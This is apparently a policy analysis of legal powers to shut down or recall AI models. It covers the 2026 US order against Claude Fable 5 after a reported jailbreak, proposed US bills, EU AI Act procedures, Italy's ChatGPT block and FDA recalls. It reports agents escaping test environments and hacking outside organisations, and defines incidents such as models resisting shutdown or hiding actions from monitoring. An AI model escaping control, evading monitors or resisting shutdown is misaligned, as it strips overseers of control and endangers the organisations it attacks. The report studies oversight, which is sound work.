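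Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The government thus used export controls to stop a model whose weights had stayed on controlled servers, while it left unrestricted the open weights that people abroad download.

### Two accounts of the danger

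David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side in an account quoted by Rozenshtein. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously and moved to fix or pause the model. An official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed the level set by Mythos.

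Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It later tested whether other models could reproduce the findings in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

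Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It believes that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards perfect, and that all safeguards have narrow gaps. It argued that a standard that justified withdrawing a model over one such gap "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

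Anthropic's comparison is the most concrete evidence either side has published, and if it is right, the report revealed no ability that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Fable 5 shares its weights with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so officials could reasonably fear that a minor way around the safeguards would lead to a more serious one. Anthropic found no sign that the technique exposed those stronger abilities.

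Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He referred members to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though strong safeguards can still have one serious gap.

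Some people suspected a political motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company was fighting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The order came in a private letter, so outsiders could not tell whether it was justified or vindictive. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what Anthropic had to do about it.

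### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to its own foreign employees, or to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. The partners were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. With such a list, nobody has to check the nationality of millions of users, and the department could perhaps have used one for the same organisations two weeks earlier.

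In a second letter, on 30 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This allowed Fable 5 to go back into service the next day.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new safeguard classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, which may still answer it.

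Even if the classifier blocks 99% of attempts, a persistent user may get past it. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, however, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs. The company also keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

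Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless in order to catch more harmful ones. It had already made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the new classifier added more false alarms to a large existing number.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its technical staff working alongside the testers. It promised to notify officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, give them new safeguards to test, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

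### What the 18 days achieved

The order took effect quickly. Amazon alerted officials two days after the release, the department sent its letter within a day of that, and users lost access less than five hours later. Restoring access took more than 18 days. The shutdown reached every copy because both models were available only as hosted services.

How much harm the shutdown prevented depends on whose account is right. If weaker models could do the same things, an attacker who lost Fable 5 could switch to one of them the same day. If the gap would have given attackers access to Mythos 5's stronger abilities, the shutdown protected the public while Anthropic closed the gap. The evidence so far favours the first account, but only Anthropic has published test results.

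Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running for other work while it trained a new classifier, and sent every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 until the classifier was ready. O'Brien and colleagues recommend narrow measures like this before a shutdown. The government would answer that it had asked for a fix and Anthropic had refused. A power to order a temporary limit on cybersecurity requests would have suited that disagreement better than a worldwide licence requirement.

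The order to cut access gave the government leverage over other developers. Under an executive order of 2 June, companies can voluntarily give officials access to a new model up to 30 days before its release. In the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this voluntary route. One person described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer said it was giving its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

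Customers lost the model even though they had no part in the dispute. Legion claimed that every day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive, according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion may have overstated the harm, since the model had been available for only three days and the company was trying to persuade a judge. Other businesses had to check every internal tool, agent and supplier that might call Fable 5, including software that automatically adopts the newest model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them that a replacement might also need new testing and legal review. An order against a model that had been in service for a year would disrupt them far more.

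The order could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein notes that a ban on foreign employees may exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. Anthropic's foreign staff regained permission to use Mythos 5 only after two weeks.

### A severity score for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to say how serious Amazon's finding was. On 30 June, Anthropic proposed one, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

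| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely available online |

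Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique in Amazon's report would get a low score for capability gain. Officials who believed it could make a cyberweapon work would have given it a high score. Anthropic and the officials would still have disagreed, but only about whether other available models could do the same thing, which a neutral tester could probably answer within days.

The June proposal did not give a formula for combining the criteria, and the choice affects how serious a jailbreak appears. Suppose each criterion is scored from 1 to 5. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new but is broad, easy and widely known would score 1, 5, 5 and 5. Adding the scores gives 16 out of 20, which looks alarming. Multiplying them gives 125 out of 625, which is more sensible given that attackers gain nothing new.

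The proposal also did not set a score at which a developer must shut a model down or a government may order it to. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. These commitments are useful, but the developer would still be scoring jailbreaks of its own product.

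### State incident-reporting laws

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most expensive models to explain how they could turn those models off, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The law that followed, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach, and the Illinois law adds independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*.

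None of these laws appears to let a state official order a model off the market. An incident report can still lead to a lawsuit, and a court may be able to restrict a model under broader laws, as nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to do in November 2026. But under a 15-day reporting deadline, a developer that learned of an incident on the day of Fable 5's release could have waited until 24 June to tell the state, 12 days after the federal government forced the model offline.

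### The FRONTIER Act

Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government a formal power to cut access to a model. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

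The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that the term applies only if the model poses a present or impending risk of materially contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from the model helping someone develop or release a cyberweapon or a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Help with a weapon counts only if the same help is not otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's evidence about weaker models would therefore have been central in the Fable 5 dispute.

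The US House of Representatives' text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets these limits:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Provisional order | Takes effect on delivery and lapses within 45 days |
| Developer's request for a hearing | 10 days after delivery |
| Hearing and decision | 30 days after the request |
| Final order | Lapses after 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding |
| Answer to a request to lift the order | 14 days after the request |

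The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before a provisional order, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. Every order must state the conditions for lifting it. Under such an order, Anthropic would have known on the first evening what it had to do, and the Secretary would have had to restore access once Anthropic did it.

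The main weakness for developers is that courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A mistaken order could therefore last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the controls on Fable 5, before a judge looked at the facts. The judge could then overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion.

The bill would allow much narrower orders than the June letter. The Secretary could restrict only certain users, uses or means of access, or require a particular safeguard. An order would normally also cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and later models trained largely on its answers, which a licence for one exact set of weights would not. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded open weights would probably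 be free to keep running them.

No federal official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would bar officials from repeating the June letter on that ground. But they might give a different reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would use the model, and a court would then have to decide the order's actual purpose.

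Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because independent, licensed assessors could adapt to new models without Congress having to write technical standards into law. The assessors would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The override would cover state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, including those in California, New York and Illinois.

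### The AI Kill Switch Act

A second bill is about models that act against their developers' intentions. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology start-up during testing. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

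The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to block users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use this ability after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Such incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, escaping control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour its developer did not intend. The order would have to be proportionate, and violations could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

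The company would have 48 hours to object to the order, and the Secretary would have five days to reply. The first stage of a pilot's emergency case has the same deadlines, but a pilot's request goes to an independent board, while the company's would go to the Secretary, who issued the order. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the objection. If the Secretary refused it or did not reply in time, the company could go to a federal appeals court.

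This bill would not have covered the Fable 5 case, because the danger came from people misusing the model and no incident had occurred. It might not even cover the OpenAI agent's escape, which prompted the bill, because the definition excludes anything that happens during structured testing and the agent was being tested when it escaped. Lawyers could argue that the test ended once the agent reached a real company's computers, but the bill should settle this explicitly.

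The bill asks the department to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure, and to consider gentler measures, including slowing the service and reverting to an earlier version. That would encourage companies to keep a working fallback. A commentary in CyberScoop nonetheless argues that kill switches are too simple an answer to unpredictable agents.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

Two days before the June letter, Anthropic had itself asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous models (Quartz, 2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, resembles the FRONTIER Act's. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's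 control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

The largest difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would cause to the developer, users and the public. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry" about the draft and points out that it does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in service.

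A judge who must weigh one side's losses, and has no instruction to weigh the other's, is more likely to leave a dangerous model running, particularly when the department has had only a day or two to gather evidence. This makes Calvin's objection stronger than a general complaint about courts. A judge can act quickly if the law allows it, as California's judges do when they suspend a dangerous doctor on written statements alone. A judge would also have protected Anthropic against the kind of unexplained order it received in June.

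Critics also object that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves and work without a licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators later. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim. A state could then do little if the department was slow to act or lost its case.

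Hashim does say that the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

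## European powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, explicitly lets authorities restrict, withdraw or recall AI products, whereas the US government had to rely on export law when it wanted Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. The Act has separate rules for systems and models. An AI system is a finished product, such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applicants. A general-purpose AI model is the trained model inside it, which can do many different tasks and may power thousands of systems. National authorities supervise most systems, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models.

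### Removing an AI system

Article 3 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines withdrawal and recall by their purpose. A withdrawal is meant to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall is meant to get a system back from the organisations that use it, take it out of service or disable it. A measure can therefore count as a recall even if some copies remain.

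Article 20 of the EU AI Act puts the first duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A provider that has reason to think such a system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell distributors and customers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

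If a national authority has good reason to think that a system presents such a risk, it evaluates the system under Article 79. If it finds a breach, it requires corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. The company has at most 15 working days to act and must correct every copy it has supplied in the EU. If it fails, the authority can ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country.

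The other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's bans. If none of them objects, the other countries must restrict the system too. If any of them objects, the Commission has six months to settle the dispute, or 60 days for a banned practice. An authority could therefore remove a system from its own market about three weeks after finding a breach, while people elsewhere in the EU wait months for the same protection. The Act also sets no deadline for the initial evaluation.

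Article 83 covers paperwork faults such as a missing CE marking (the EU's product-safety mark), a missing entry in the EU database or unavailable technical documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 83* page. The authority sets a deadline for fixing the fault and can order a withdrawal or recall if it persists, even if nobody has shown that the system is dangerous.

### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

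In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the high-risk rules were delayed because technical standards and some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans, for example on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
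| Authorities' powers under Articles 79 and 83, and most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk duties, including Article 20, for uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

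Authorities have the power to remove systems before most providers have a duty to correct them. According to a recital (explanatory passage) of the Act, reproduced by Springlex, the Article 79 procedure covers high-risk systems, banned systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. Until December 2027, it will mostly apply to banned systems and transparency breaches. Article 83 will rarely apply until then, because providers do not yet need the paperwork it covers.

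The December 2026 ban partly fills a gap left by app stores. It covers systems designed to make nude images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban by advertising a nudify app as a general photo editor.

The Omnibus also sets out who enforces the rules. The AI Office has sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over systems built into very large online platforms. Grok meets both conditions because xAI makes both the model and the chatbot, and the chatbot is part of X. A small developer's nudify app that runs on someone else's model usually falls to a national authority. If a national authority suspects a problem with a system that the AI Office supervises, it can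 ask the Office to act, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

### From an alert to a request to withdraw a model

The Act gives the Commission a sequence of powers over general-purpose models. The Commission can start using them on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send this alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it uses its powers in response to an alert.

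Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself after consulting the Board. RGPD's *Article 92* allows testing if the documents were not enough to show whether the provider complies with the Act, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Systemic risks are dangers of large-scale harm from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, or loss of human control. Since an alert alone can justify testing, the Office can skip the request for documents in an urgent case.

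The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists what the Commission may then ask of a provider:

- to comply with its basic duties, such as documenting the model
- to reduce a systemic risk, if testing has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- to restrict supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. This procedure would have suited the Fable 5 dispute.

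Article 93 lets the Commission ask for mitigation only after a worrying test result, but it does not state this condition for withdrawal. Read literally, the article would let the Commission ask for a withdrawal on weaker evidence than it needs to ask for mitigation. A court would probably not accept this, because the article allows only "necessary and appropriate" requests and EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

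Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring a request under Article 93 or for withholding documents or access. But the Commission cannot itself switch off a model, and Article 101 has no daily penalty for a provider that keeps the model running.

For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. At the maximum rate, the penalties would reach 3% of annual turnover after 219 days (0.03 × 365 ÷ 0.05) and keep growing. If a company sells both a chatbot and the model behind it, the AI Office may have more power over the chatbot than over the model, provided that the chatbot has broken a rule that already applies.

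### Access, deadlines and the right to reply

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these cases work. The European Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting computers, and can inspect and modify the model's internal state during a conversation. Its access can include everything the provider's employees can reach. It can also make the provider turn off logs of the testers' activity, so that the company cannot learn and prepare for the tests.

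AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the March draft (PPC Land, 2026). It wanted to limit access to what was "necessary and proportionate", and complained that a provider could not contest the terms before having to comply. The final regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is looser, and still has no separate procedure for contesting the terms.

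The Commission must send a provider its preliminary findings before imposing a fine and allow at least 21 days for a reply, up from 14 in the draft. The reply can run to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions, but cannot share it with their client. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

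### Interim measures

Under the final text, as in the March draft, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight, before a full investigation. The power closely resembles the summary suspension of a doctor.

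Because an interim measure requires a breach, the Commission has no clear basis for one if a provider has followed every rule and its model still turns out to be dangerous. It would have to argue that the danger itself shows the provider assessed the risks badly.

The regulation also sets no expiry date for an interim measure and no deadline for a later hearing, whereas a provisional order under the US FRONTIER Act would lapse within 45 days. A provider could challenge the measure in the EU courts, but it would normally stay in force unless a judge suspended it.

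A model provider would have a serious legal argument against interim measures. The Act's articles on models do not mention them. They appear only in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under powers to set detailed arrangements for testing and fines. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of a law but cannot add major new powers. The Commission could answer that an interim measure is only a faster form of the withdrawal that Article 93 already allows. No court has yet decided the point.

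### The shortest lawful path

The Act sets few minimum periods, so the speed of an ordinary case depends mostly on the AI Office. Article 94 extends a right from general EU product law to model providers, who get at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure unless the matter is too urgent. The table combines the legal minimums with hypothetical times for a fast-moving case.

| Step | Legal minimum | Assumed time |
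|---|---|---|
| The panel sends an alert and the Commission informs the Board | None | 1 day |
| The AI Office consults the Board, gets access and tests the model | None | 10 days |
| The provider comments on the planned request | 10 working days | 14 days |
| The Commission requests withdrawal | None | 1 day |
| The provider refuses and the Commission sends preliminary findings | None | 7 days |
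| The provider replies | 21 days | 21 days |
| The Commission decides on a fine | None | 14 days |

The request would come after 26 days and the fine after 68. At the earlier example's rate of 200 harmful interactions an hour, a model would produce 124,800 of them before the request. An interim measure could skip most of these steps. If the Commission needed three days to make its prima facie finding and adopt a decision, the total would be 14,400 harmful interactions.

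European action would probably take longer than three days, because someone has to show both that the model is dangerous and that the provider broke the Act. Even three days would be slower than the US order against Fable 5, which arrived within a day of Amazon's warning. But the provider would have a formal decision and a legal standard to challenge.

### What a recall can mean for a model

The EU AI Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. Article 93 also applies these terms to models but doesn't define them for that use, so the Commission and the courts will have to adapt the existing definitions.

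Withdrawing a hosted model is nearly the same as recalling it. According to Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, the Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Each answer from a hosted model is arguably a new supply, so a provider that stopped supplying the model would also disable it for existing users, as a recall does.

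Such a shutdown would cover only the EU. A provider would not need to cut off users worldwide, as Anthropic did when it could not check their nationality, because it can usually estimate a user's country from their internet connection. Some Europeans would get round the block by routing their traffic through another country. European businesses that had built products on the model would lose it, while their foreign competitors kept it.

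For an open-weight model, a withdrawal could require the developer to remove the weights from its own site and its repository page. A recall is harder, but the developer could publish a warning, ask users to delete the model and offer a corrected version. If "recall" means the same for models as it does for AI systems, these steps might satisfy the law even though many copies would remain, because their aim is to take the model out of service.

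Authorities could fill some of the gap through the rules on systems. They can investigate a product that a company builds on a withdrawn model and order its removal, as long as the product itself breaches a rule. But they would have to find each product separately. The Act does not cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it gives authorities no power over a private user who runs the weights on a home computer.

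### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to use its powers over models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other companies' models. It prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", an informal exchange with the provider, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini on WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

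Limited staff is one reason for the AI Office to start gently. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the Office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and to act early, since the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The EU also faces political pressure against enforcement. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price".

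Two incidents that summer provided the first test. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had first reported the story on 14 October.

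Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The security questions include whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the Commission.

A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations may follow in December or January. No provider appears to have withdrawn or recalled a model under the Act so far.

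OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so the Commission has already taken far longer than the 26 days in the hypothetical case. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's powers began only in August, after both escapes had ended. But the five months from disclosure to a possible opening of proceedings suggest that the length of most cases will depend on the AI Office rather than on the legal minimums.

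### Whether the research exemption covers escaped agents

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Some lawyers argue that this excludes both incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by Stanciuc, thought the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The Act's text supports arguments both for and against applying the exemption. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did attack real organisations. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, which fits an accidental escape poorly.

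The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The argument is strongest when a company tests a model it already sells, and weakest for a new, unreleased model. Under a broad exemption, the Act would not apply at the stage when a model has the fewest safeguards and developers know least about what it can do.

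Even if the Commission wins this argument, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy for an unreleased model, because there is no supply to stop. The Commission would need to require safer testing environments, better monitoring or a pause in certain tests.

### Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT

Data-protection authorities have acted much faster than the AI Office. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they can order a company to stop processing personal data. Because a chatbot has to process what its users type, such an order can effectively shut it down. Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT long before DeepSeek's app was removed from Italian app stores.

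| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2023 | A fault lets some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, with immediate effect |
| 31 March 2023 | OpenAI blocks ChatGPT in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante sets conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns |
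| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts a decision to fine OpenAI €15 million |
| 21 March 2025 | The Court of Rome suspends the decision |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls it |

The order came ten days after the breach, and the block lasted four weeks. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, gave people too little information and did not check users' ages.

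To get the order lifted, OpenAI had to explain how it used data, rely on consent or "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training, and let people object to that use or ask it to correct or delete false information about them. It also had to ask users' ages immediately and introduce a stronger age check later. OpenAI made enough of these changes to reopen the service before the deadline. These requirements were public, unlike those in the Fable 5 case.

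The block covered ChatGPT rather than the model behind it. Microsoft's Bing, which also used GPT-4, stayed available in Italy. ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere, and Italians who hid their location could still reach it. The Garante can also act only when there is a problem with personal data. If a model helped people plan cyberattacks but handled their data lawfully, a privacy authority would have no obvious reason to stop it.

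The Court of Rome annulled the fine against OpenAI that the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced in December 2024. The Garante had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failed to be transparent, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court annulled the fine because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and that the court did not examine the alleged breaches. Under the GDPR, the authority where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time of the alleged breaches but later opened one in Ireland.

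Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is a fair summary of the penalties, but the emergency order had changed the product three years before the court ruled. The AI Act avoids the jurisdiction problem for general-purpose models by letting only the Commission enforce its rules on them. As a result, if the AI Office is slow, no national authority can use the Act to block a model in the meantime.

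## Recalls of AI software that is a medical device

No company appears to have recalled a model under the EU's AI Act so far, but manufacturers have recalled dozens of AI medical devices in the United States. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) supervises these recalls under the same rules it applies to recalls of pacemakers and X-ray machines. The rules cover AI used to look for tumours in scans or irregular rhythms in heart traces, but mostly not the chatbots that millions of people ask about their health.

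### Which software counts as a device

US law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The software may be part of a machine, such as a CT scanner, or a separate product, such as a program that checks scans for signs of a stroke. In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition, including programs for hospital administration, healthy living and patient records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

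Congress also excluded some software that advises health professionals. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the FDA's current guidance, lists four conditions that such software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
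- It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Whether the FDA enforces its device rules can depend on how far ahead a program predicts. The FDA does not intend to enforce them against a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future heart trouble for a doctor to consider. It does enforce them if the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, probably because the doctor has less time to question the result.

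The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices are in Class II and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. By September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. Most are for radiology.

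### From a fault to a correction

A recall usually starts with the manufacturer, which may hear of a fault from a hospital or find it in its own tests. If a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days. The deadline is five working days if the problem needs immediate action, according to *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

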